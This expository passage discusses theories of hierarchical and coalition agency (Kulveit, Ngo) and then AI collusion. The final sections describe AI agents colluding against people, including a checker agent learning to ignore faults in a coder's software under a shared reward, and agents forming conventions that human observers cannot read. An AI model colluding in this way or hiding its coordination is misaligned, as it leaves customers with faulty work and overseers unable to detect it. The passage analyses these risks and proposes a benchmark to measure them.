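Kulveit leads a group that studies systems made up of both people and AIs (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). His *Hierarchical Agency* considers systems in which it helps to treat at least two layers as agents, a *superagent* and the *subagents* that compose it. A corporation is a good example because we can often predict what it will do from its goals and strategy, whereas the movements of a random crowd are better predicted from the behaviour of individuals and the physics of crowding. A superagent need not be powerful or give orders. A university's tea society,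 for example, may have some agency of its own but very little influence over its members.

Kulveit thinks AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of such systems. Softmax needs one too, because its plan depends on recognising when a group has become an agent. Such a theory might also show when a superagent's goals have begun to work against its subagents, though it would not by itself determine whose goals should prevail.

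Ngo's *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* looks for principles that apply to agents of any size, from parts of a mind to whole societies. He treats larger agents as coalitions of smaller ones that keep their own goals, and wants coalitions to decide in ways that give members no reason to lie about what they want.

Choosing the plan with the highest total value to members fails this test. Suppose plan A is worth 3 to Anna and nothing to Bram, while plan B is worth 4 to Bram and nothing to Anna. If both are honest, the coalition chooses B, but Anna can get A chosen by claiming it is worth 10 to her. When cells share the same genes, selection does little to favour cells that exaggerate their needs, but people and AI systems would often have a reason to exaggerate theirs. A coalition therefore seems a better model for them than a body, because it doesn't require its members' interests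 to have already merged.

### When cooperation is collusion

Lewis Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI systems might collude, meaning they cooperate with each other against people's interests. Better cooperation among AI systems is therefore not always good for people. *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a related argument by Carichon and colleagues that individually well-aligned agents can still develop harmful behaviour as a group, which tests of single agents would miss.

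Suppose one agent writes software, another checks it, and both score a point whenever the software passes. The shared reward gives them a common interest in overlooking faults, which leaves the customer with faulty software. They need no secret agreement, since the checker can learn that it scores more by not reporting faults. Rewarding the checker for every real fault it finds would set the two agents partly at odds, which the customer needs in this case.

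Skills that make an agent a good teammate could make collusion harder to detect. Agents in Cogs vs Clips have to develop shared conventions out of movements and simple signals, which a person watching may not understand. The score also measures only how well the team does, so it can't distinguish agents that create something useful from agents that gain at an outsider's expense. To measure the difference, a benchmark could include people outside the team, let the agents score more by misleading them, and count how often the best teammates do so.
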